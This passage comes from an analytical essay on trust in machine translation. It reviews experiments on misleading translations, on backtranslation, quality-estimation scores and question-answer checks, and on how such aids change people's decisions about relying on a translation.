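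The first and fourth translations were correct, and the second and third contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three types of error. Some visitors got clumsy wording that didn't point to the wrong picture, such as "the children's bros in the library room" for children's books. Others got fluent mistranslations that didn't point to the wrong picture either, and the rest got fluent mistranslations that did.

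The same mistranslation could be harmless or harmful depending on the pictures. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens," but *chicas* can also mean "girls," and the English version was "There were several girls in glasses." For some visitors, the correct picture was a globe of screens showing women in glasses, so the translation still led them to the right answer. For others, the correct picture was a wall of framed screens, and the translation pointed to the wrong picture, which showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.

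The visitors' level of Spanish made a large difference. In the table, "noticed" means that a group rated faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones.

| Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose worse when misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Misleading errors cut the odds of choosing correctly to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation (Xiao and colleagues report a coefficient of −2.18 on the log odds). Someone who would pick the right picture nine times in ten with a correct translation would pick it about half the time with a misleading one.

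The type of error had no detectable effect on confidence. Visitors who knew more Spanish were somewhat more confident overall, but people who had followed a misleading translation to the wrong picture were not noticeably less confident than people given a good translation. Asking unaided readers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find bad translations.

Visitors with no Spanish didn't notice even the clumsy wording, which is odd because English speakers had spotted it when the team was testing its materials. The small sample may explain this. The 63 people were split three ways, so about 21 people saw each type of error, with two faulty translations each, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. Or people who know no Spanish may assume that a strange English word stands for something strange in the original.

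### What people learn from an error

At the end, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to use the tool again. The average was 2.81 after clumsy wording, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless mistranslations. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third but did not differ significantly from each other. Xiao and colleagues conclude that experiencing the impact of an error was enough to make people reconsider relying on the tool.

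A difference of 0.1 between misleading and harmless mistranslations is weak evidence for that conclusion. No group saw four good translations, so there is no baseline for measuring how much errors in general lowered people's willingness. Willingness was lowest after clumsy wording, even though it hadn't pointed anyone to the wrong picture. People seem to have reacted to errors they could see at least as much as to errors that had consequences for them.

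Trust can also recover quickly. In Martindale and Carpuat's study, it returned to its earlier level as soon as participants saw the next good translation. Both experiments were short, so neither shows what happens over months of use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people in German-speaking countries, describes users adjusting their trust in language models to the context. Adjusting trust in this way would also be sensible with MT if users found out when it had failed.

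The museum visitors learned straight away whether they had chosen the right picture, but readers outside an experiment usually don't get such feedback. They can see a garbled word at once, but a fluent mistranslation is discovered only if something goes wrong and someone traces it back to the translation. People therefore learn mostly about clumsy errors from everyday experience. If a new system stops making those, its users will probably conclude that it has become reliable, whether or not it still gets meanings wrong.

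### Did visitors believe the translations?

In the museum study, Xiao and colleagues argue that people without good Spanish relied on bad translations because "they do not know what else to do", rather than out of high confidence. These people could not evaluate the English and had no other information to use.

Visitors who knew less Spanish gave translations lower ratings overall and were less confident in their choices, yet they still tended to follow the English when it was misleading. They seem to have vaguely doubted all the translations without being able to tell which ones to distrust.

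But the experiment can't really distinguish this from overtrust, because visitors had to choose a picture and a wrong choice had almost no consequences for them. It makes sense, then, to follow the English whenever it is more likely than not to point to the right picture. A visitor who is 55% sure of the translation will make the same choice as one who is 99% sure. Because the design gave visitors no alternative, the experiment can't show that people rely on MT for lack of one.

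The ratings are ambiguous as well. Visitors who knew some Spanish, more than three-quarters of the sample, didn't rate misleading translations significantly lower than correct ones. We would also expect this result if they simply believed the misleading translations.

Visitors with less Spanish were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, as were those who had seen misleading errors, but the comparison didn't help them much. Someone with a little Spanish can recognise *instrumento* or *idiomas* and feel that they have checked the translation, without knowing that *chicas* has two meanings.

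The study has other limits. The team produced the mistranslations by sampling several language models and by corrupting the Spanish text, for example with misspellings. Half of the translations each visitor saw were wrong, a far higher share than current systems produce from Spanish. About 71% of the visitors said they never or rarely used MT, so their habits may differ from those of regular users. But people who volunteer for a study at a language museum probably read more carefully than most, and they were still misled.

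Another experiment suggests that readers can misunderstand a translation without feeling any doubt. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, translation students read ChatGPT-4o's translations of earthquake instructions without seeing the English. One instruction told drivers who had stopped during the earthquake to "proceed cautiously" once it was over. Of 48 Spanish readers, 35 took the translation to mean only that they should keep being careful, and one chose "not sure". About a third of the Chinese readers misunderstood an instruction about doorways, and none chose "not sure".

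The students were saying what the text meant, not whether they trusted it, and the researchers had shortened the instructions in a way that left a higher proportion of errors. Readers also corrected some bad wording themselves. The Chinese verb used for "cover" usually refers to covering fire in battle, but 94% understood that they should find something to shelter under. Context helps when the literal meaning is absurd, but much less when the wrong meaning is sensible advice, as it was for the drivers.

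People do sometimes rely on translations they don't believe, like the family doctor who used Google Translate out of desperation, but the museum study doesn't show how common this is. To show that, an experiment would need to give participants an alternative to relying on the translation, like the paid retranslation in Han and colleagues' study.

### Why the remedy depends on the reason

Warning people that machine translation is less reliable than they think helps only those who overtrust it. This follows from the threshold rule, p > h/(h + b). People who already doubt machine translation but use it anyway need an alternative or a way to check the translation.

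Suppose a translated letter has a 70% chance of being correct, but Ana believes the chance is 95%. She could have an interpreter on the phone within the hour, so relying on a correct translation now gains her only 1 point, while relying on a wrong one loses her 7. She should therefore rely on the letter only if its chance of being correct is above 7/8, or 87.5%. Her belief is above that threshold, so she relies on the letter when she shouldn't. A warning that lowered her belief to 70% would lead her to call the interpreter.

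Ben has the same letter and correctly believes that the translation has a 70% chance of being right. He has no interpreter, so he gains 4 if he relies on a correct translation and loses 4 if he relies on a wrong one. His threshold for relying on it is therefore 50%, and the expected value of doing so is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6. He learns nothing new from the warning. If it frightened him into thinking that the chance was below 50%, he would reject a translation worth using.

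Giving Ben the interpreter's number would improve his decision. His threshold would rise to Ana's 87.5%, and he would call even if he trusted the translation as much as before. A check that sorted good sentences from bad ones could also help him. Ki and colleagues, among others, have tested whether such aids improve decisions.

A hospital or council whose staff rely on bad translations could find out why by making an interpreter quick and free to reach. If staff switch to the interpreter, they were probably using machine translation because they had nothing better. If they keep using it, they may be trusting it too much, although some may just find the app more convenient.

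## How a person can check a translation without reading it

A person without an interpreter can still test a translation they can't read. They can have a machine translate it back, run software that scores it, ask the same questions about both texts and compare the answers, or ask a second language model to look for errors. Each method replaces a question the person can't answer, such as whether the Chinese is right, with an easier one, such as whether two English sentences match. But the English sentences can match despite an error in the Chinese, or differ even though the Chinese is right.

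### Translating it back

In backtranslation, a sender translates the output back into her own language and compares the result with what she wrote. If the meaning has changed, the error could have happened in either translation.

| Outward pass | Return pass | What the sender sees | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Her own meaning | Correct all-clear |
| Right | Wrong | A different meaning | False alarm |
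| Wrong | Right | The error, unless her own wording is ambiguous | Correct alarm or hidden error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually a garbled text, but the second error may undo the first | Correct alarm or hidden error |

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, describes a false alarm from Babelfish, an early free translation website. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, then back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." A sender who saw that would probably throw away a usable translation. Somers also describes an error that back-translation hid. Babelfish turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, *melharuco para o tat*, then back into a perfect "tit for tat".

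Back-translation can also miss errors in ordinary words with two meanings. In January 2016, researchers at the University of Arizona ran 100 patient instructions through Google Translate, from English to Spanish and back. One instruction recommended "eyelid scrubs" for inflamed eyelids. The Spanish used *matorrales* (scrubland), but the phrase came back as "eyelid scrubs". Another mentioned "re-staging" a patient's cancer, which means assessing again how far it has spread. The Spanish used *puesta en escena* (the staging of a play), but it came back as "re-staging".

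In both cases the return pass was accurate, but English has one word for both meanings, so the wrong Spanish word came back as the right English one. The same could happen with "discharge". Suppose a nurse writes "Rest for two days after discharge" and the Spanish has *descarga*, which suggests an electric shock or the unloading of a truck, instead of *alta*, the word for leaving hospital. *Descarga* translates as "discharge", so the nurse could get her own sentence back.

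Translating the text back into English can also hide a mistake by correcting it. One Arizona instruction gave a dose for ibuprofen and another for acetaminophen. The Spanish translation listed both drugs and then both doses, so it was unclear which dose went with which drug. In the English back-translation, each dose was next to the right drug.

Bilingual judges found the Spanish unsafe in nine of the 100 instructions, but the English back-translation looked unsafe in only three of those nine. It also looked unsafe in two cases where the Spanish was fine. The Spanish and the back-translations were almost identical in average quality, but differences in the quality of the back-translations accounted for only about 36% of the differences in the quality of the Spanish from one instruction to the next (R² = 0.355).

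Nine unsafe translations are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a text counted as unsafe if any one of four judges thought so. People who read only English might catch more errors than the bilingual judges, because they rated an average of 92.5% of the returned texts safe, against 98.7% for the bilingual judges. But that extra suspicion would also lead senders to reject more good translations.

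Somers had already found backtranslation unreliable for judging whole systems. He used five free systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. He scored both translations with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text, and the correlation between the outward and return scores was −0.04. When the systems couldn't analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, and the return translation then recovered many of the original words in a scrambled order. Somers acknowledged that such scrambled sentences earn credit under BLEU. A different metric gave a correlation of 0.61, so the poor result was partly due to the scoring.

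Backtranslation now seems to be a good way to rank language models, which don't work word by word. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had six versions of three models translate English passages into seven languages and back. Another model graded how much of the meaning survived. The resulting ranking closely matched (a rank correlation of 0.94) ratings on LMArena, a website where the public compares models' answers.

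Six versions is a small sample, and LMArena's users rate answers of all kinds, not just translations. More importantly for a sender, a method can rank models correctly over hundreds of passages and still be wrong about many individual sentences. Somers similarly said that an average over a long text might be informative even though the result for a single sentence is not.

Skorobogat and colleagues also inspected some translations by hand and found that stronger models often left awkward phrases awkward on the return pass, because they were instructed to translate faithfully. This should make accidental repairs, like the one to the ibuprofen dose, rarer. It would not help with "re-staging", where a faithful return pass hides the error.

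The method is also less informative for poorly served languages. In a harder test, Skorobogat and colleagues translated passages through four languages in a row before returning them to English. The best model's results were acceptable for 97% of passages when all four languages were well served, but for only 59% in the African and South American chains. When so many round trips fail, the sender can learn little from a bad result about which translation step went wrong.

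Anyone who uses a chatbot to translate the text back into English should do so in a new conversation. In the old one, the original English is still part of the model's input, and the model may copy it instead of translating.

### Scores, labels and highlighted words

Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. It needs only the source text and the machine's output, so people can use it whether they are translating from a language they cannot read or into one.

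*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, including COMETKiwi. Developers train a model of this kind on translations that bilingual people have rated. The model converts a source text and its translation into numbers and calculates a score from them. Training software compares that score with the human rating and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. After many repetitions, the model can score translations that nobody has rated. COMETKiwi's training data came largely from ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, so it mostly covers the mistakes of older translation systems.

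In Lavie and colleagues' illustration, a system translates *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" and the translation gets a score of 25%. On the scale most of their human raters used, 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect.

A doctor can't do much with a score of 72%, so a developer may choose a cut-off and display a label such as "OK" above it and "needs checking" below it. A higher cut-off lets fewer bad translations through but rejects more good ones. In 2026, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for these systems, added a task that involves judging only whether a passage is free of errors. WMT (2026) counts a passage as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 and marked no errors in it. The organisers warn entrants to verify that cut-off before applying it to other scores. Style problems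 also count as errors, so a passage can fail without putting a patient at any risk.

Other systems mark the words that seem wrong. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues) describes a Google model that predicts the location, severity and type of each error. A patient reading a translated letter could use these highlights to decide which phrase to ask about. They are much less useful to a doctor who sees three highlighted Chinese characters and doesn't know which part of her English they came from.

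These systems are not yet good at finding serious errors. Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 entrants were much worse than humans at locating errors and judging their severity, and that performance varied widely between languages. In special tests, some evaluators sometimes rated fluent text as a good translation even when it was unrelated to the source. Scores also agreed poorly with human judgments in languages with little training data, including those where translation itself is worst.

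The organisers had deliberately picked difficult texts, so the systems may do better on a simple appointment reminder, though how much better is hard to say. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that researchers have no established way to measure how well automatic evaluators detect errors. A vendor's claim to catch 90% of serious errors would therefore depend partly on how the vendor counted errors.

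### Asking both texts the same questions

A sender may overlook a difference between two long sentences, even though it would be obvious in a short answer. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) applies this idea in a question-answer table, much as a doctor asks a patient to repeat instructions.

One of their sentences about COVID-19 states that, of 7,162 patients, 2,692 (37.6%) had at least one underlying condition or risk factor and 4,470 (62.4%) had none. A language model breaks the sentence into simple facts, and a second program discards any that the sentence contradicts. Another language model then uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions. Google Translate turns the Spanish translation back into English. Finally, the model that wrote the questions answers them twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.

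For this test, the researchers had altered the Spanish so that the two groups of patients swapped places.

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the backtranslation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many cases are there? | 7,162 | 7162 |
| How many patients had a condition or risk factor? | 2,692 | 4470 |
| What percentage had one? | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| How many had none? | 4,470 | 2692 |
| What percentage had none? | 62.4% | 37.6% |

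The backtranslation still contains all the original numbers, so a hurried sender might miss the swap. The table makes it easy to see.

But the table can't show an error that the backtranslation has hidden. If someone asked what the cancer patient's next step was, both answers would be "re-staging". The table can also miss an error that no question covers, and Ki and colleagues found that it was poor at detecting changes of degree, such as "high" becoming "very high".

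False alarms also happen, particularly when software compares the answers. AskQE can score the two answers by the words they share, which makes "Throw it away" and "Discard it" look like a disagreement. A person reading the table would see that they mean the same thing.

Ki and colleagues tested how often backtranslation hides errors. They planted serious errors in translations into five languages, then used Google Translate to translate the text back into English. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that between 83% and 94% of the errors were still visible in the English, depending on the language and the type of error.

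That is far better than three out of nine in Arizona, and newer technology may explain some of the improvement. But the planted errors also made the test easier, because Ki and colleagues started with reference translations and used another model to insert the mistakes. Google Translate was therefore not translating its own errors back. A sender who uses one system for both passes doesn't have that advantage.

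AskQE worked less well on errors that translation systems had made themselves. In a collection of medical texts marked up by professional translators, the average word overlap between answers was 0.736 for translations with only neutral issues and 0.688 for those with critical errors. These averages are so close that a person often couldn't use the score to distinguish a dangerous translation from a good one.

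Ki and colleagues then simulated a user who accepts or rejects translations according to the score. The simulated decisions matched the professionals' judgments 75.75% of the time, compared with about 60% to 69% for the QE systems they tested. They also tried a cruder rule that rejected a translation only if it had more than five mismatched answers. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly all of them, yet it still matched the professionals 74.19% of the time. AskQE's score was therefore barely better than accepting almost every translation, and the QE systems were worse.

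No people took part in the simulation. Someone who reads the questions and knows which ones matter may decide better than a cut-off does, but only an experiment with people can show whether that is true.

### Asking a second language model

A sender can also paste the source and the translation into another language model and ask it to list any errors, explain them in English and rate their seriousness. This avoids the main weakness of backtranslation, because the model works directly from the foreign text. It could flag that *puesta en escena* refers to theatre, which comparing the English source with the backtranslation would not reveal.

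But the explanation is also machine output. The model may describe an error that isn't there or label a wrong sentence correct, and a sender who can't read Spanish will find both equally convincing. She can at least check a specific claim about a word in a dictionary, but not a comment like "The tone is slightly unnatural."

*M-GATE* notes that to judge a translation directly, a model must be at least as capable in the target language as the translator is. Such judges are least reliable in languages with little training data, and they tend to rate their own output higher. Using a different company's model should reduce that bias. In the 2025 competition, large language models were best at identifying which translation system was better overall, but they did less well at judging individual passages, which is what a sender needs.

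Asking a model "What is wrong with this translation?" may also encourage it to find something wrong. It is probably better to ask whether the translation has any errors that would change what the reader does, and to ask for the exact words and their meaning for each one.

### What a clean result is worth

None of these checks can prove that a translation is right, but they can change how likely it is to be right. Suppose that 8% of sentences contain a harmful error, the rate that Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese in 2019. Suppose also that a check flags 70% of the bad sentences and, by mistake, 15% of the good ones. These two rates are invented. Out of 1,000 sentences, we would expect:

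| Result of the check | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 56 | 138 | 29% |
| Not flagged | 24 | 782 | 3% |
| All sentences | 80 | 920 | 8% |

This is Bayes' rule, which for a sentence that passes the check gives

P(wrong | not flagged) = (0.08 × 0.30) / (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.85) ≈ 0.03

A clean result cuts the risk that a sentence is mistranslated from 8% to about 3%, and a flag raises it to about 29%. Most flagged sentences are still right because far more sentences were translated correctly in the first place.

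The check is worth running only if it could change the decision, which with these rates means that the person relying on the translation needs to be between 71% and 97% sure it is right. A doctor who needs to be 95% sure should withhold an unchecked sentence, which has a 92% chance of being right, but can hand over one that passes, which has a 97% chance. If she needs to be 99% sure, as with the drug dose in the earlier example, she should wait for an interpreter even if the sentence passes. A museum visitor who needs to be only 50% sure can use a translation even if the check flags it, because it still has a 71% chance of being right.

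A whole sheet is harder to check than a single sentence. If ten sentences all pass and their errors are independent, there is still about a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. A sheet of ten good sentences also has about an 80% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.85¹⁰), so a doctor who rejected every flagged sheet would reject most of the good ones. She would do better to reword the flagged sentence or ask someone about it.

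The Arizona results show that a weaker check achieves little. Nine of the 100 Spanish instructions were unsafe. Of the 95 whose returned English looked safe, six were unsafe, so a clean backtranslation lowered the risk only from 9% to about 6%. A flag was more informative, since three of the five flagged instructions were unsafe, though five is a tiny sample.

### When the checker shares the translator's blind spots

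A second check lowers the risk further only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose it has the same 70% detection rate and 15% false alarm rate as the first. If the two checks fail independently, a sentence that passes both has only about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the second check passes exactly the same sentences as the first, the risk stays at 3%, even though the sender feels more confident.

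Real checks probably share some mistakes but not others. A system that has learned the wrong meaning of a rare drug name may use that meaning when translating in both directions. Models from different companies are safer to combine, but they may have been trained on many of the same web pages and so share some mistakes. AskQE and plain backtranslation are a poor pair because both depend on translating the text back into the original language.

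Training can make the overlap worse. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026)

 describes models trained with a reward for sentences that survive the trip into another language and back. The study found that translation improved in both directions across six languages. But a sentence that comes back intact is weaker evidence when the model has trained for exactly that. A model could earn some of the reward by leaving a difficult English word untranslated, since that word will return unchanged. Scores have the same problem. Some systems generate several translations and use a QE model to choose one, so the winner will score well on that model whether or not it is accurate.

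### Leaving less to check

A sender can also reduce errors before any check by writing text that is easier to translate. In the Arizona study, each extra school grade of reading difficulty raised the odds of an unsafe translation by about 12%. Mentioning a medication multiplied the odds by about five, but there were so few unsafe translations that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.07 to 22.7. The researchers suggested showing doctors the reading level of their text as they type and moving doses out of free text into a structured part of the form.

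The researchers didn't test whether rewriting an instruction makes its translation safer. Difficult sentences may be mistranslated partly because they describe complicated treatments, which are still complicated when described in short words. Reading level is also a crude guide because the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "Please get labs on an empty stomach" scores as easy to read, but its Spanish translation meant roughly that the patient should put on laboratories.

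It is therefore at least as important to choose words with only one likely meaning:

| Original | Clearer version |
| --- | --- |
| Hold the kidney medicine | Stop taking the kidney medicine |
| Rest for two days after discharge | Rest for two days after you leave the hospital |
| Get labs on an empty stomach | Do not eat before your blood test |

Clearer wording also makes backtranslation more useful. If the machine mistranslates "after you leave the hospital", the backtranslation is much less likely to reproduce the same English words and hide the error.

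When staff send the same messages repeatedly, people can translate them in advance. A phrase library stores English sentences with their human translations. A nurse searches for "Are you allergic to any medicines?", and the app displays or plays the stored translation in the patient's language. She chooses from the English sentences, so she can see if the search brings up the wrong one.

The stored translations can still be wrong, as the professional translations in Seattle sometimes were. But a second translator can review each phrase once, and every later patient benefits from any correction. Sentences with blanks to fill in need more care, because changing "one tablet" to "two tablets" can change other words in the sentence in some languages.

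A phrase library can't cover everything a doctor might need to say, and staff may be tempted to use a phrase that is only nearly right. It also works mainly in one direction. A nurse can use it to ask where the pain is, and the patient can point, but if he answers at length, she again has to rely on a translation she can't check.

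## Experiments on whether checks improve decisions

Most of these checks leave the sender to interpret the result and decide what to do. Researchers have measured how well people do this in three experiments with senders who could not read the translation. The first two used translation systems that have since been replaced, so their error rates are out of date, but the way people responded to the checks is probably still informative.

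An aid can raise the number of errors people catch without making them better judges of translations. For example, a doctor who becomes more nervous about all translations will catch a few more errors, but she will also withhold more good translations. We need separate results for good and bad translations to know whether an aid helps people tell them apart or only makes people more cautious.

### Rewording a message until it comes back right

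In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write messages for web forms in Czech and Estonian. Each form showed the message to send, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants typed it in their own words, saw the machine translation and could reword their English as often as they liked. Three aids appeared in random combinations: a backtranslation, red highlighting on English words that had probably caused errors, and suggested paraphrases. Participants then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated its quality, also from 1 to 5.

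Backtranslation raised people's confidence in the translations by about 0.6 points but made no significant difference to translation quality. Confidence averaged 4.15 when backtranslation was the only aid and 2.84 when highlighting was the only aid, while quality was almost the same, at 4.24 and 4.13.

Rewording a message sometimes improved the translation but could also make it worse. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech said "Englishman" instead of the language. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. In another message, about an identity card that "has expired", the participant changed the wording to "out of date", which made the Czech worse by suggesting that the card was obsolete.

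Zouhar and colleagues compared earlier and final versions of the messages that participants had revised. When backtranslation was the only aid, the final translation matched the participant's English better, by 0.33 points, but that English had moved 0.24 points away from the message on the form. The translation ended up only 0.10 points closer to the intended message, which could easily be chance. Participants may have been adjusting their English until the backtranslation matched it, and losing some of the intended meaning, although the researchers note that the raters may have marked down harmless rewording.

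The extra confidence may have been justified, because most of the translations were good. The weak correlation between confidence and quality across translations (0.14) is more worrying. But that figure combines all the aids, and correlations tend to be low when nearly all the translations are good. Participants also never had to choose between sending a doubtful translation and holding it back, so the experiment can't show whether backtranslation would have helped them catch the bad ones.

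### Scores and backtranslations in the emergency department

Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 physicians to decide whether to rely on Chinese translations of discharge instructions. Each physician first judged all 28 translations without help. They then judged the same translations again, 35 physicians with Google Translate's backtranslation and 30 with a label from a quality estimation (QE) model.

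Each translation received one of three labels: consistent with the source, keeping most of the meaning, or keeping only some of it and missing significant parts. The researchers set the score cut-offs for these labels using 125 sentences that one bilingual physician had rated. The middle label covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a small change in score could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

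Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the QE label, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. However, physicians with backtranslation did better on the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of each group that decided correctly on seven of the 28 sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With backtranslation | With QE label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
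| Epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| An opioid painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of this. Four of the 14 sentences the model labelled "consistent" were inadequate. Of the nine sentences with a moderate or worse clinical risk, it labelled two "consistent". It gave both high-risk sentences the middle label, and nearly half of the physicians who saw that label on the antibiotic sentence would have handed the translation to a patient. A translation can keep most of a sentence's meaning and still get the dose wrong, and that label doesn't show which part is missing.

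Physicians also didn't always follow the label when it was right. The epilepsy sentence had the worst label, but a fifth of the group would still have handed over the translation.

A physician who handed over only the sentences labelled "consistent" would have been right on 19 of the 28, or 68%. If that physician had rated their confidence at 3 every time, they would have scored about 21, close to the QE group's actual 19.6. The group therefore did about as well as people who always followed the label without being very sure of it. To do much better, they would have needed better labels or a way to tell when a label was wrong.

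### Four aids for a Spanish translation

Ki and colleagues tested a wider range of aids. They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Each person judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance twice, first alone and then with one of four aids. They decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review. Bilingual annotators had judged ten safe and ten in need of review.

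One group saw errors highlighted in the Spanish, and another read a short assessment of the translation, written by the language model Llama 3 70B. The third group got a backtranslation, and the fourth got a question-answer table.

| Aid | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with aid | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 |
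| Model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 |

All the gains except the one for highlights were statistically significant. The paper reports some gains as percentages of the starting accuracy, such as 18.7% for backtranslation, but its average improvement of 8.32% is in percentage points.

People who used the question-answer table were the most accurate, and Ki and colleagues call it the most effective aid. But the same people had also been the most accurate without it, and they improved slightly less than the backtranslation group. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups was not significant. With 18 people in each group, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the table to a backtranslation, which anyone can get from a free translation app.

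Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each translation a second time. No group judged the translations twice without an aid, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could account for much of the highlights group's 5.4-point gain, but probably not all of the backtranslation group's 11.3-point gain. The physicians' experiment had the same weakness.

### Better choices or more caution

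The appendix to the Spanish experiment lists how often people changed their minds about good and bad translations, so we can work out how each aid affected decisions about both.

| Aid | Good translations shared | Bad translations withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question-answer table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |
| Backtranslation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Model explanation | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
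| Error highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |

The backtranslation group made 360 decisions and shared 214 translations before seeing the aid. With the aid they again shared 214, but 21 more of them were good. Since they shared just as many as before, the whole gain came from better telling good translations from bad ones, rather than from greater caution. The question-answer group shared slightly fewer translations than before, but more of the good ones.

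People became more cautious after reading model explanations, sharing 181 translations instead of 216. If they had dropped 35 at random, they would have shared about 110 good translations and 71 bad ones. They shared 124 good and 57 bad, so the explanations also helped them tell good translations from bad. Backtranslation helped more with this, however, and people who read explanations withheld more good translations than they had when judging alone.

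The physicians who used backtranslation may have had a similar problem. They scored higher than the QE group on inadequate translations and lower on adequate ones. Their overall score barely changed from baseline, so any gain on inadequate translations must have been nearly offset by a loss on adequate ones. This looks more like caution than an improved ability to tell good translations from bad.

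This result doesn't show that the physicians decided badly, because confidence-weighted accuracy doesn't account for how much harm or good each decision does. If a wrong antibiotic instruction does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, it is worth withholding up to 20 right instructions to catch one wrong one. A hospital that weighed errors this way might well prefer backtranslation, even though it hardly improved the physicians' average score.

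### Good translations withheld

When they had no aid, participants in the Spanish experiment withheld 27% of the good translations (underreliance) and shared 49% of the bad ones (overreliance).

Half of the translations in that experiment were bad, and so were 13 of the 28 in the physicians' experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences. In ordinary use most translations are good, so withholding good ones matters more. Suppose again that 8% of sentences are bad, as Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese, and that people share good and bad translations at the same rates as in the Spanish experiment. For every 1,000 sentences, we would expect:

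| Aid | Good, shared | Good, withheld | Bad, shared | Bad as a share of all shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 674 | 246 | 39 | 5.5% |
| Error highlights | 687 | 233 | 37 | 5.1% |
| Model explanation | 634 | 286 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Backtranslation | 746 | 174 | 30 | 3.9% |
| Question-answer table | 781 | 139 | 25 | 3.1% |

People given explanations share as many bad sentences as people given question-answer tables, but withhold twice as many good ones. Compared with people who have no aid, they withhold 14 more bad sentences and 40 more good ones, so explanations are worth using only if a bad sentence does at least about three times as much harm as a good one does good. The question-answer table is better than no aid whatever the stakes, because people who use it share more good sentences and fewer bad ones.

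Even with the table, about 3% of the shared sentences would be bad, which is too many for someone who needs to be 99% sure. Most of the withheld sentences would be fine. These figures are rough because people who rarely saw bad translations would probably become less suspicious and share more translations, both good and bad.

Caution also had no downside for participants in these experiments. People judging the Spanish translations could ask for a bilingual review without waiting or paying for it, and the physicians were to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

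Han and colleagues showed 45 participants English translations of French recordings. All but 13 knew more than basic French, so most could at least partly check the English against what they heard. Participants chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation, and a computer program then used the resulting text to answer a question. A right answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each retranslated sentence. Participants lost six points if they left in an error that led to a wrong answer.

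One group saw probable errors highlighted in the English. The program answered 70.0% of questions correctly with highlights, compared with 64.6% without any aid, but the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5. People often sent any sentence with a highlight for retranslation, even if it didn't need it. The highlights would have appeared to help if retranslations had not lowered the score.

The fall came mostly from people fluent in French. Those with only basic French scored slightly higher with highlights (41.8 against 39.6), but each group had just four or five of them, so the difference is very weak evidence. As the task went on, people with basic French, who were the most like readers who don't know the language at all, tended to send off more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, while the others got better at picking the ones that mattered. Practice seems to have made those with basic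 French more cautious without improving their choice of sentences.

Ki and colleagues also report over-reliance and under-reliance, but on the aid rather than on the translation. They count people as over-relying if they change a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid, and as under-relying if they stick with a wrong decision. Someone who still chooses to share a bad translation after seeing the aid therefore counts as under-relying, despite relying too much on the translation. This describes 52 of the 76 cases of under-reliance in the backtranslation group. In the explanation group, 31 of the 48 cases of over-reliance were people who had rightly decided to share a good translation and then changed their minds.

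### Verdicts and material for comparison

QE labels, highlights and model explanations assess the translation for the sender, while backtranslations and question-answer tables give the sender something to compare with the original. In the Spanish experiment, people's decisions improved about twice as much with material to compare as with assessments.

One likely reason is that the sender knows what matters. A doctor who reads a backtranslation with the wrong drug in it will see that the error is serious. She can also dismiss a harmless difference, such as "begin" for "start", which a scoring model might penalise. A label such as "retains most of the meaning" could describe a translation with a clumsy phrase or one with the wrong drug.

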